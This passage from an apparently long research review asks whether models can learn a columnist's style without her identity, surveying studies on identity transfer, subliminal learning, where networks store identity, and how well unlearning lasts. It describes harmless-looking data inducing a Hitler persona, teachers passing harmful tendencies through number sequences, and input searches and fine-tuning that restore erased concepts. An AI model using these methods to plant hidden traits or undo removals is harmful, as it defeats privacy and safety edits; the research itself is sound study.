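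A developer who wanted a model to learn Pellow's style without her identity could hire a ghostwriter to imitate her columns and train the model on the imitations. If the August result carries over, the model would be less likely to connect the style with Pellow's name than if it had trained on her own columns. But if the imitations carry the ghostwriter's fingerprint, the model might connect them with the ghostwriter instead, provided it had also trained on the ghostwriter's other work.

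### How far this carries over to people

The proposed cause of the July result could apply to human writers as well as AIs, because it only requires that the student's pretraining data contained enough of a style next to a name. Models can already name many well-published people from a single unsigned text, so they must have learned such connections for humans. Fine-tuning on those people's unsigned writing should therefore bring up their names at least some of the time. It wouldn't bring up the name of a columnist whose archive exists only on paper, because the student wouldn't have learned to connect that name with the style.

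But chatbots are an unusually easy case, because a model asked which AI it is has only a handful of likely answers. Even before any fine-tuning, a quarter of OLMo's replies identified it as GPT. A model asked which columnist it sounds like would have to choose among thousands, most of whom appear only rarely in its training data.

The questions would also have to change. Even after fine-tuning on human answers, OLMo claimed to be GPT 45.5% of the time. A model that writes exactly like Pellow might similarly answer "Who are you?" with the name of a chatbot, because people mostly ask chatbots that question. Asking whose style it is writing in would be more informative.

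Developers also train chat models to give their own names correctly, which probably explains why the July effect was uneven among chat models and nearly absent in some. Nobody trains a model to deny that it writes like Ruth Pellow, so in this respect the experiments with chatbots could understate what would happen with people.

### Facts that add up to a person

Training on facts about a person can also lead a model to take on that person's identity. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues described a dataset of 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a question about favourite music with the answer Wagner. Each answer was harmless by itself, and none was unique to Hitler. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 adopted a Hitler persona and behaved badly on unrelated subjects.

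Betley and colleagues explain results like this in terms of probability. Fine-tuning favours whatever persona makes the training answers likely, weighted by how readily the model would adopt that persona in the first place:

P(persona | answers) ∝ P(answers | persona) × P(persona)

Suppose each answer is ten times as likely from Hitler as from an ordinary assistant, and the answers are independent. If the odds against the Hitler persona start at a billion to one, ten answers make that persona ten times as likely as the assistant, and with ninety answers the starting odds hardly matter.

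However, a model could fit the data just as well by giving Hitler's answers only to biographical questions and behaving normally otherwise. Betley and colleagues suggest that training tends to avoid special cases like this because they are more complex. They offer this explanation after the fact, and say they have no general theory that predicts how a given dataset will affect a model.

In this experiment, facts conveyed the identity, since a preference for Wagner is a fact about Hitler, not a habit of speech. Even if a developer removed Pellow's name from her columns and rewrote them in neutral prose, the references to Hull, nursing and the newspaper could still lead a model to her, provided it had already learned about her from other data. A test of style therefore has to remove such facts from the training data, or either the facts or the style could explain the result.

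Another experiment by Betley and colleagues comes closer to style. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that used 19th-century names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century. It said that the United States had 38 states and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention. Word choice was enough to make the model adopt the perspective of a whole period, but a period is much less specific than a person because millions of people wrote in it.

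"Persona" may be too strong a word for what the Hitler model learned. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same kind of data and asked it "Who are you?" It often answered as Hitler, but it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" They conclude that the model brings up Hitler and Nazi ideas in any context and doesn't hold a coherent persona.

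That weakens the claim that the model took on someone's identity, but not the claim that it learned an identity link. If a model fine-tuned on harmless facts about Pellow started producing her name whenever anyone asked about identity, she would have much the same complaint whether or not the model had also taken on hers.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Models can also pass on traits through text that has no style or facts in the ordinary sense. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They checked that the output contained only numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on it. The student's preference for owls rose substantially. Preferences for other animals and for trees also transferred, and a teacher that gave harmful answers could pass on that tendency too.

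This only worked when the teacher and the student came from the same base model. GPT-4.1 nano could pass a trait to a copy of itself but not to Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose both models start with weights θ, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to JᵀJd. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

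dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, and moves towards it whenever Jd isn't zero. The prompts could be about anything. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs differ for other reasons as well, and the argument no longer holds.

Other experiments also found that the effect stays within one family of models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Qwen students chose tigers in 8.4% of their answers before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured tigers, and in 2.6% afterwards. Research summarised in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) suggests that the effect is brittle even within a family.

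The July result is a different phenomenon, because Claude's name reached OLMo and Qwen, which don't share its weights. Rewriting the text also mostly stopped the transfer in two models. A human author doesn't share starting weights with any model, so there is no reason to think Pellow's identity could reach a model subliminally from her own columns.

An identity could perhaps pass between two models. If a developer fine-tunes a model on Pellow, has it write text with no trace of her style, and trains another copy of the original model on that text, the copy might still pick up some of what the first model learned. Lee and colleagues' method of training a new student from random weights should avoid this, because the student doesn't share the teacher's starting point.

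### The missing test with human authors

The closest existing experiment with people is an imitation contest described in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty et al., 2025). It used 30 versions of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on the books of one living author. Every training prompt asked for the "style and voice" of that author by name. Because this taught the model to link the name with the style, the experiment can't show whether training on the style alone would have had the same effect.

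Leaving out the name would be easy, but the characters and plots in novels can also identify their authors. A better test would copy the July design. Forty writers would answer the same everyday requests in their own styles, without mentioning themselves. Before any fine-tuning, an open base model should be able to name half of them from unsigned writing, but not the other half. A researcher would fine-tune a separate copy of that model on each writer's answers, then ask each copy whose style it was writing in and where that person grew up.

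Each copy would need to be compared with copies fine-tuned on other writers, because fine-tuning on real prose can bring back unrelated text the model has memorized. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) showed that models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels recited books by more than 30 other authors. A copy trained on Pellow's answers should name Pellow more often than a copy trained on her rival's answers does.

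The test should also include imitations, as the August experiment did. Skilled human imitators would answer the same requests in each writer's style, and the researcher would keep only the answers that the writer's regular readers accepted as genuine. If a model named Pellow both after training on her own answers and after training on the imitations, the style that readers recognise would be enough to carry her identity. If it named her only after training on her own answers, the link would depend on something that neither the imitators nor her readers had noticed. If it never named her, although it could recognise her unsigned columns before the training, a developer could train on her style without strengthening the link to her name.

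## Is identity stored apart from skill inside the network?

In the LEACE example, most of Ruth Pellow's style survived only because the representation also had a dedicated signal for her identity. Editing a model's weights poses a similar problem, because removing Pellow can damage anything else that uses the same weights.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested how much separate storage matters when removing knowledge from a model. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking for anywhere from none to all of the training steps. The more they used it, the more the model separated biology from other subjects. They then tried to remove biology from every model with the same three unlearning methods. With two of the methods, the most separated models lost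 about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated one for the same amount of forgetting. With the third, they lost about three quarters as much. The masking may also have changed the models in other ways, but this is good evidence that separate storage makes removal less damaging.

The evidence that a network stores identity separately from skill is strongest for facts about people, though still partial. It is much weaker for writing style, mostly because researchers have measured something else.

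### Following a face and a name through the layers

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about photographs. They fine-tuned each model on invented people so that it could give a person's home city or occupation from either their photograph or their name.

These models turn a photograph into a series of image tokens, which a language model processes together with the words of the question. Each layer of the language model has two main parts. Attention copies information between positions, for example from a name to the end of the question. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the representation at each position separately.

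Ko and colleagues first used causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model might receive Pellow's photograph and the question "Where does this person live?" In the corrupted run, it receives the same question with someone else's photograph, so the right answer becomes unlikely. The third run repeats the corrupted one, but the researcher replaces one component's output, such as that of the MLP in layer 8 at the image tokens, with its output from the clean run. If the right answer becomes likely again, that component was carrying information about Pellow.

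The score S for each run is the log-probability of the full correct answer, and the component's indirect effect is

S(restored) − S(corrupted)

Suppose the probability of "Hull" is 0.5 with Pellow's photograph and 0.01 with the other one, and restoring the MLP output raises the second probability to 0.1. The indirect effect is log 0.1 − log 0.01, or about 2.3. Complete recovery would give log 0.5 − log 0.01, or about 3.9.

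In LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, a name had its largest effect through the MLPs in layers 0 to 5, and a face through those in layers 7 to 12. Attention mattered most later, at the final position of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. Ko and colleagues suggest that a name can act early because its spelling is enough, whereas the model has to assemble a face from many image tokens.

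A model can therefore reach what it has learned about a person from at least two kinds of input, and a developer may have to block both. Ko and colleagues tried this on LLaVA by removing answers to questions that used names, then answers to questions that used photographs. When they changed only the MLPs they had traced for each type of question, accuracy on photograph questions about the forgotten people fell from 72% to 38%, while accuracy on name questions about other people hardly changed, from 36% to 34%. When they updated the whole language model in both steps, accuracy fell only to 64% on the same photograph questions, but to 18% on the name questions about other people.

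### Moving the facts to another model

Tracing shows where information passes while the model is answering, but a layer can pass on information that other layers store. To find where the information is stored, Ko and colleagues used a weight transplant. They copied weights from a version of LLaVA fine-tuned on the invented people into the original LLaVA, which had never trained on them. They started at the first layer, added more layers each time, and measured how much the score for the correct answers rose.

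Copying only the MLP weights gave 79% of the improvement from copying both the MLP and attention weights, while copying only the attention weights gave 58%. MLP layers 8 to 15 added the most, and they overlap with the layers where tracing had found the effect of a face. A transplant in a second model, Qwen2.5-VL, gave a similar pattern.

Ko and colleagues conclude that the model stores identity chiefly in the MLPs. That seems right, but the attention weights' share is still large, at 58%. The two shares add up to 137%, so the MLP and attention weights must partly duplicate each other's contribution. A developer who cleaned only the MLPs might leave much of the identity information behind. The percentages are shares of the gain in log-probability, so the MLPs' 79% doesn't mean that the model could answer 79% of the questions.

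The test also needs a copy of the model from just before it learned about the person. Ko and colleagues had one because they had added the people to the model themselves, in a short round of LoRA fine-tuning. A model learns about Stephen King from documents scattered throughout pretraining, so no version exists that lacks King but is otherwise the same.

### Measuring the overlap with vision

Even if a developer knows which weights store a fact, changing them is risky if the model also needs them for something else. Ko and colleagues estimated this risk with a Fisher overlap. For each invented person, they asked two sets of questions about the same photograph. One set needed stored knowledge, such as where the person lives. The other needed only the picture, such as the colour of the person's hair. For each set of questions and each weight θⱼ, they calculated

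Fⱼ = average of (∂S/∂θⱼ)²

A weight's F value is large if a small change in the weight would change the score for the answers a lot. The overlap for a component is the cosine between its two lists of F values, one for each set of questions. It is 1 if both sets depend on the weights in the same proportions and 0 if they depend on entirely different weights. Suppose a component has three weights, with F values (4, 1, 0) for the home city and (0, 1, 4) for hair colour. The cosine is 1/17, or about 0.06, so changing the first weight probably wouldn't affect the model's answers about hair.

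The overlap was highest in the parts of the model that process the image before it reaches the language model, lower in the language model's attention, and lowest in its MLPs. Editing the MLPs, which stored most of the facts, should therefore interfere least with vision.

Squaring the gradient removes its sign, so the measure can show that two tasks use the same weight, but not whether a change that harms one would harm or help the other. The skill measured here is describing a photograph, so the overlap between facts about Pellow and the ability to write like her could be much higher or lower.

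### Editing only those layers

Ko and colleagues turned these findings into an unlearning method called PAVA (Pathway-Aware Visual-attribute Anchoring). It ranks the MLP layers by their traced effect for faces and trains LoRA adapters only in the top quarter, which in Qwen2.5-VL were layers 7 to 13 out of 28. The training suppresses the facts with negative preference optimisation, and an anchor trains the model to repeat its earlier answers about the hair, clothing and background in the same photographs. The developer therefore needs no retain set, which might contain other people's private data.

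The table shows the percentage of correct answers about people in photographs after Qwen2.5-VL unlearned 5% of those people. GPT-4o-mini judged an answer correct if it contained any specific fact from the true answer.

| Weights that the unlearning changed | Forgotten people | Retained people |
|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 84 | 83.4 |
| All layers | 60 | 73.5 |
| MLPs with the largest traced effect | 50 | 76.8 |
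| The same MLPs, with the anchor (PAVA) | 36 | 74.9 |
| MLPs with a middling traced effect | 66 | 72.3 |
| MLPs with the smallest traced effect | 16 | 17.2 |
| Random MLPs | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention layers around their traced peak | 74 | 76.5 |

PAVA more than halved the correct answers about forgotten people and lowered those about everyone else by 8.5 points. The model still gave the right kind of answer 98% of the time, such as naming a place when asked where somebody lived. The anchor allowed deeper forgetting, and on LLaVA it also helped the model keep describing the forgotten people's photographs.

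Strangely, updating a random quarter of the MLPs broke the model, while updating every layer left it working. Perhaps the training settings suited some layers much better than others, in which case the table makes the traced layers look more special than they are.

PAVA was also less effective elsewhere. When it was used to make Qwen2.5-VL forget 10% of the people, correct answers about them fell only from 89% to 73%. With the newer Qwen3-VL, they fell from 80% to 62%. That is no lower than with ordinary negative preference optimisation, although PAVA preserved knowledge of the other people much better. All these figures come from single runs.

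Ko and colleagues also repeated the tracing in Qwen2.5-VL on four more groups of 25 invented people. Three groups gave the same seven layers, and the fourth differed by one. The layers therefore seem to hold facts about people in general, so facts about Pellow would be in the same layers as facts about every other columnist. This would explain why the model also got worse on the people it was meant to retain. Choosing the right layers helps to separate facts about people from visual ability, but it helps much less to separate one person from another.

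Ko and colleagues acknowledge that models may store information less neatly for real people, whose details appear repeatedly across the web. The invented people in their study also wrote nothing, so PAVA removes only facts about them, and there is no style for it to preserve or remove.

### Neurons and features for people

A dedicated signal for one person would have to be narrower than a layer. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes some candidates in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. These were single neurons that responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of the written name, including one that responded to Donald Trump.

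The Trump neuron also responded to Mike Pence, though more weakly, so its activation does not identify Trump alone. Goh and colleagues found no neuron for the actor Jennifer Aniston, only one for the television show *Friends* that responded to her. Deleting a neuron like these would also affect the person's colleagues, and Pellow is far less likely than Trump to have a neuron that responds mostly to her.

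Networks generally represent more things than they have neurons, so most neurons respond to a mixture. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the mixture. It converts a representation x into a much longer list a(x), in which nearly every number is zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

x ≈ a(x)W + b

Each row of W is a direction in the original representation, called a feature. The training loss has two terms:

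‖x − (a(x)W + b)‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second counts the numbers in a(x) that aren't zero, and λ controls how strongly training penalises them. The autoencoder therefore has to rebuild each representation from a few features, which often have a recognisable meaning. Some versions fix the number of active features instead. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) uses one of these to look for features associated with recurring habits in generated books. It has 82,944 features, of which only 64 can be active for each token.

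Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to study how Google's Gemma 2 models handle names. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group and not the other. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of name. One was active for Michael Jordan, and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

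These features also affect the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma chat model refused nearly all of 100 questions about names it didn't know, and could also refuse a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, the model made up facts about a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" feature apparently works by weakening the attention that normally retrieves facts from a name.

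A developer could presumably use the "unknown" feature to make a model respond as if it had no information about Ruth Pellow, but the facts about her would remain in the weights. The feature also isn't specific to her, because it marks only whether the model recognizes a name, not whose name it is.

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's representations that correspond to character traits. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a program generates answers that show a trait and answers that don't, then subtracts the average representation of the answers without the trait from the average of those with it. Adding this vector to the model's representations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. Developers can also monitor the vector to see whether fine-tuning is changing a model's character.

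One could make a vector for Pellow in the same way, by subtracting the average representation of other people's columns from the average for hers. The vector might well make a model write more like her, but it would combine her sentence lengths, her interest in potholes and any link to her name.

### Looking for style

Style doesn't seem to be stored in one place in the network. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, studied text encoders fine-tuned to recognise whether two academic passages have the same authors. Simple probes could detect habits such as average word length, punctuation and the use of function words at every layer. The same was true of an encoder with no training on authorship, so fine-tuning hadn't created the information about these habits.

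The fine-tuned encoders used the information at different depths, although Kulumba and colleagues had started both from the same pretrained model and used the same training data. One version averaged the representations of all the words in a passage before comparing two passages, while the other compared them word by word. The researchers ran each encoder on a passage by the wrong authors, replaced one layer's representations with those from a passage by the right authors, and checked whether the encoder still preferred the right passage. It did so reliably from about layer 10 with averaging, but only from layer 16 with word-by-word comparison.

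Their explanation is that averaging gives every word the same small influence on the score, so the encoder has to gather the evidence of authorship early, in a form that survives the averaging. An encoder that compares individual words doesn't have to do this. If that is right, it would be a mistake to look for the layer that stores Pellow's style, because the location would depend on how the network has to use the style. These encoders only compare texts, though, and a model that writes may be organised differently.

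Studies of text generators have mostly found where the model uses the author's label. *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-Neo with one tag for each novelist. In the deeper layers, the tag received 10–28% of the model's attention, compared with about 3% expected by chance. This shows where the model uses the label to select a novelist, but the novelist's writing habits could be stored in any layer. Neurons that respond to an author's prose don't reliably show where those habits are stored either. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports that deleting neurons that distinguished Herman Melville's prose from an imitation often raised the score for literary style, although the paper's effect sizes contradict each other.

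The same problem affects the best study of artists. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) examined PixArt-α, a picture model with 28 blocks (similar to layers). For each artist, they measured how strongly the name influenced the picture in each block. They then gave the most influential blocks a version of the prompt without the name, while the other blocks still received the full prompt. Doing this in four blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of the artists. Picasso typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh about twelve.

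An artist's name, which here links the style to the person, often has its effect in a small part of the network. That is encouraging for a developer who wants the style without the name. But like the usual test of style erasure, the experiment doesn't show whether a description without the name would still produce the style.

Zarei and colleagues also used the method for unlearning, fine-tuning only five blocks to remove each of 30 artists' styles. This worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model and did less damage to other styles. In the picture model FLUX, withholding a celebrity's name from the most influential blocks removed the celebrity more effectively than the same treatment removed an animal. That fits the idea that the model handles a particular face more locally than a general category.

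### Does the location tell a developer where to edit?

All of this assumes that finding a fact helps a developer to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that it often doesn't. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then used ROME, a method that edits one MLP layer, to replace each fact with a false one, such as moving a university in Madrid to Sweden. They repeated each edit at several layers and measured its success as

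(p′ − p)/(1 − p)

where p is the probability of the false answer before the edit and p′ is its probability afterwards.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the traced effect for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. If tracing had found the right places, edits should have worked best in the layers with the largest traced effects. ROME worked well in almost every layer except the last, so there may have been little variation left for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

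They suggest that each layer adds to a running representation, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Something similar may be true for pictures. When Zarei and colleagues tried every run of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α, the best run reduced artists' styles slightly more than the six blocks they had picked based on the influence of the artist's name.

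A successful edit also doesn't prove that the edited place stored the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best edit at each location and found that edits at random places could work as well as retraining the full model. This weakens one argument for PAVA. Before concluding that the traced layers are special, one would have to find the best training settings for the random layers too.

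PAVA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who found that the choice of layer matters a great deal and that tracing an individual fact doesn't help with that choice. Ko and colleagues chose one set of layers for everybody, and their weight transplant provided evidence of storage that tracing alone couldn't.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that tracing a model's output is a poor guide to which parts to edit. They found that editing the parts it picked out was often no better than editing the whole model. They think such tracing tends to pick out the parts that turn a stored fact into an answer. Changing those parts can block the usual answer while leaving the fact in place.

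They looked instead for where the model retrieves the fact. For athletes, they trained a probe at each layer to predict the sport from the model's internal representation. Where the probe's accuracy rose quickly, the MLPs were presumably adding the sport to the representation. Edits to those MLPs held up better when the question became multiple choice and were harder to reverse. Hase and colleagues had mainly measured whether the answer changed, but the location may matter more if the aim is to remove the fact.

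*LACUNA*, whose models hold invented people's details in a known set of weights, supports this reply. The test measures how often a randomly chosen weight from that set shows stronger signs of editing than one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. The best existing unlearning method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, even though it suppressed the forgotten people's email addresses almost as well as a method given their location. That method scored 0.915 and left fewer addresses for a later attack to recover.

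SimNPO's result again illustrates Hase and colleagues' point that a method can change a model's answers without finding the weights that store them. The other method shows that knowing the location would still be useful, but a developer would know it only if training had stored the facts about the person in a known set of weights. In an ordinary model, those facts may not be confined to any small set of weights.

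### Facts, faces and styles

A network seems to store facts about people partly apart from general skills such as describing a picture, but mixed with facts about other people. Faces probably overlap more with one another than these facts do. The erasure method CARE did less damage to other celebrities' faces by leaving alone what the faces had in common, and PIU needed to adjust only a small part of a face generator. So the information specific to one face may be fairly compact, even though drawing that face depends on what the model has learned about faces in general.

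Style is probably the least separate from skill. Its elements can be detected throughout a text encoder, and a model needs many of them to write at all. The link from a name to a style does seem compact, at least for artists. If the same is true of columnists, a developer might be able to cut the link between Pellow's name and her habits without destroying the habits. Anyone who knew those habits would still be able to recognise her.

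The missing measurement is the overlap between the weights a model uses to identify Pellow and the weights it uses to write like her. A researcher could adapt Ko and colleagues' Fisher overlap to measure this, using one set of requests to name the writer of her unsigned columns and another to continue them. Because any two writing tasks will share some weights, the researcher would compare the overlap with the result for continuing a rival's columns. The researcher would ideally use authors the model had learned about in pretraining and keep the sign of the gradients.

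A low overlap still wouldn't prove that the two can be separated, for the reasons Hase and colleagues give. The researcher would have to edit the model until it could no longer name Pellow, then check whether a description of her style that left out her name still produced columns that sounded like her.

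## Does removal last, and what else does it remove?

A developer who has edited Ruth Pellow out of a model will probably check the result by asking for her by name. Many methods pass this check but fail when somebody tries to bring the erased person or thing back. The methods that resist this better have often damaged the model's other abilities. A few recent defences have much better reported results, but their designers ran the tests themselves, on old models and with few people.

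Much of the detailed evidence concerns objects such as churches and golf balls, so it applies only partly to people. A model that regains a removed concept only roughly can still generate a golf ball, but a face it generates will not be that of the person who was removed.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

A picture generator given a meaningless string of letters still tends to draw a coherent picture. So if a model edited to remove churches draws something else when asked for one, it may still be able to draw them. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the edit avoidance if it only changes what the model draws for that prompt, so that other inputs could still produce a church, and destruction if it makes pictures of churches unlikely whatever the input.

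They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a picture model from 2022, with ten objects and three artists' styles. One method was UCE. The others were:

- ESD-x, which applies ESD only to the cross-attention layers
- ESD-u, which applies ESD to the main network more widely
- RECE, which edits the model repeatedly, each time removing inputs that would still produce the concept
- gradient ascent on pictures of the concept
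- task vectors, which fine-tune a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then change the original's weights in the opposite direction
- STEREO, which searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

Lu and colleagues then tried to recover what each method had erased. In an input search, a program looks for a list of numbers that makes the edited model draw the erased object when the list replaces a word in the request. In a prompt search, the program looks for wording that has a similar effect. Neither search changes the edited model's weights. In a third test, the original model runs the first 10 of 50 drawing steps and the edited model finishes the picture. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column shows how often it recognised other objects that the edit should have left alone.

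| Method | Ordinary request | Input search | Prompt search | Finishing the original's picture | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
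| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful when the request is ordinary. But the input search brought back the objects UCE had erased in 71.2% of pictures, close to the unedited model's 78% on such objects. For STEREO, the search succeeded in only 6.3% of pictures, but the model's accuracy on other objects was just 52.8%, so STEREO had apparently removed about a third of its ability to draw them. The rows are ordered from least to most damage, and the input search's success rate falls in almost the same order.

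The methods don't divide cleanly into avoidance and destruction. STEREO scored 3.2% when the original model had drawn only the first five steps of the picture, but 21.2% after ten. The original may already have sketched the object by then, so this test can exaggerate what the edited model retains. The task-vector model resisted the input search, yet it could still fill a hole in Van Gogh's *Starry Night* with something recognisable. Another test, which added extra noise during drawing and kept the best of 24 attempts, recovered 21.9% of UCE's objects and 1.1% of STEREO's. It sometimes produced a church when both searches had failed. A developer who ran only one of these tests could easily get the wrong impression.

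None of the thirteen concepts was a person. The percentages also leave out the three styles, because Lu and colleagues scored those by how well a picture matched a written description. The table therefore doesn't directly measure how securely a method would remove Pellow's face or a painter's brushwork.

### Remembering or learning again

All such tests may teach the model the thing they are meant to detect. The input search used 100 pictures of each object, and GUIDE's experiments showed that a face generator can draw celebrities who weren't in its training data if it gets the right input. So a successful search shows that the edited model can draw the object, but the model may not have retained it from training. Checking this would require running the same search on a model not trained on pictures of the object, which Lu and colleagues didn't have.

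Retraining makes the problem worse. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to undo the erasure with a little fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model either on example pictures or, without pictures, by training it to exaggerate its response to the object's name, which is roughly ESD in reverse.

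The original model's objects were recognisable 74.88% of the time. ESD reduced this to 0.48%, after which the reversed training raised it to 76.68% and training on pictures raised it to 46.98%. UCE reduced it to 11.24%, after which the reversed training raised it to 48.80% and training on pictures raised it to 58.25%. (The paper's text gives 59.03% for the reversed training on UCE, but the ten individual scores average 48.80%.) Restoring a cassette player took under seven minutes on one graphics card.

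The return after ESD was complete. But the paper does not make clear whether the response that the reversed training exaggerates came from the edited model or the original. If it came from the original, the training partly copied the lost ability back into the edited model.

The results for style show how much a test can add to a model. ESD lowered the average match between pictures and artists' names from 0.219 to 0.093, and the reversed training restored it to 0.217. Training on example pictures raised it to 0.666, three times the original score. Restoring what ESD removed can't explain a score above the original, so the example pictures must have supplied much of the increase. The seven-minute result for the cassette player also shows little without a comparison, since a model that had never been trained on pictures of one might have learned to draw it almost as fast. Lee, Foote and colleagues'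 experiment with Korean included such a comparison.

### Facts that come back without being taught

In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test for language models that avoids most of this difficulty. Suppose a developer makes a model forget ten facts about Pellow, none of which implies any other. The tester retrains the model on eight of them, including her home town and her nursing, and then asks about the other two, including the quarrel with her brother. If the model gets those two right, it must have kept them, because the retraining didn't include them.

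*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88% with the best unlearning methods of the time. It also cites research that found that even fine-tuning on an unrelated task can accidentally undo unlearning. A newspaper that fine-tuned an edited model to write headlines might therefore bring back facts about Pellow without meaning to.

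Xiao and colleagues attribute this to where unlearning changes a model's representations. A model's representations of a set of texts vary a lot in a few dominant directions and only slightly in the many others, called minor directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from 2024, unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions. Retraining then often reversed over 90% of the change in those directions, but much less in the minor ones.

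The dominant directions are those that many of the texts share, so retraining on some of the texts also restores the rest. Eight facts about Pellow could restore whatever the model uses to retrieve facts about her, and the quarrel would come back with it. In a simplified mathematical model of training, the share of the change that retraining reverses in direction k is about

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is how much the representations vary in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose cσₖ² is 0.05 for a dominant direction and a hundredth of that for a minor one. After 60 steps, retraining has reversed about 95% of the change in the dominant direction and 3% in the minor one.

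To fix this, they make the change in the minor directions. Before calculating the unlearning loss, they subtract from each representation its average direction and its most dominant ones, so that changing those doesn't reduce the loss. They combined this with existing methods, including MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking trains a model's MLPs so that their outputs on unwanted text have nothing in common with the original outputs. CIR removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

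The table shows the percentage of held-back questions answered correctly before and after retraining on the other facts. One set of questions was about cyberattacks and the other about the dates of 20th-century events.

| Method | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, retrained | Dates, unlearned | Dates, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 27.0 | 51.5 |
| With minor directions | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.0 | 49.5 |
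| With CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| With both | 25.9 | 31.6 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

The original model scored 57.6% on the cyber questions and 68.4% on the dates. MLP Breaking alone therefore lost nearly all of its effect on the cyber questions after retraining, while the combination kept most of it. CIR contributed more than the new technique, which alone only lowered the retrained score from 55.8% to 52.0%. But the new technique did help when added to CIR, and a reasonable test supported the explanation for why. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, the retrained score on the cyber questions was 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone.

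The combination also did less damage. The model scored 65.1% on a test of general knowledge before unlearning, 61.8% after MLP Breaking and 64.7% after the combination. In Lu and colleagues' table, by contrast, lasting removal came with a loss of other abilities. CARE similarly preserves shared directions when it erases a face. Perhaps an edit does less harm and lasts longer if it changes only what is specific to the target.

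However, the formula implies that the protection only delays the reversal. In the example, 6,000 steps would reverse 95% of the change in the minor direction too. Xiao and colleagues argue that this won't happen in practice, because the corrections from different texts cancel out in the minor directions, but their experiments used limited retraining. They also tested neither styles nor facts about private people. Style could be a harder case, because habits like sentence length show up in every text a person writes and so may well lie in the dominant directions that this method avoids changing.

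### Erasing the face as well as the name

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, argue that most picture methods target the wrong thing because they redirect a name to something else but leave the model able to draw the face. VisualErase instead trains on pairs of pictures. To remove Taylor Swift, Xiang and colleagues took 50 pictures of her and replaced the face in each with an invented one, keeping the pose, clothing and scene.

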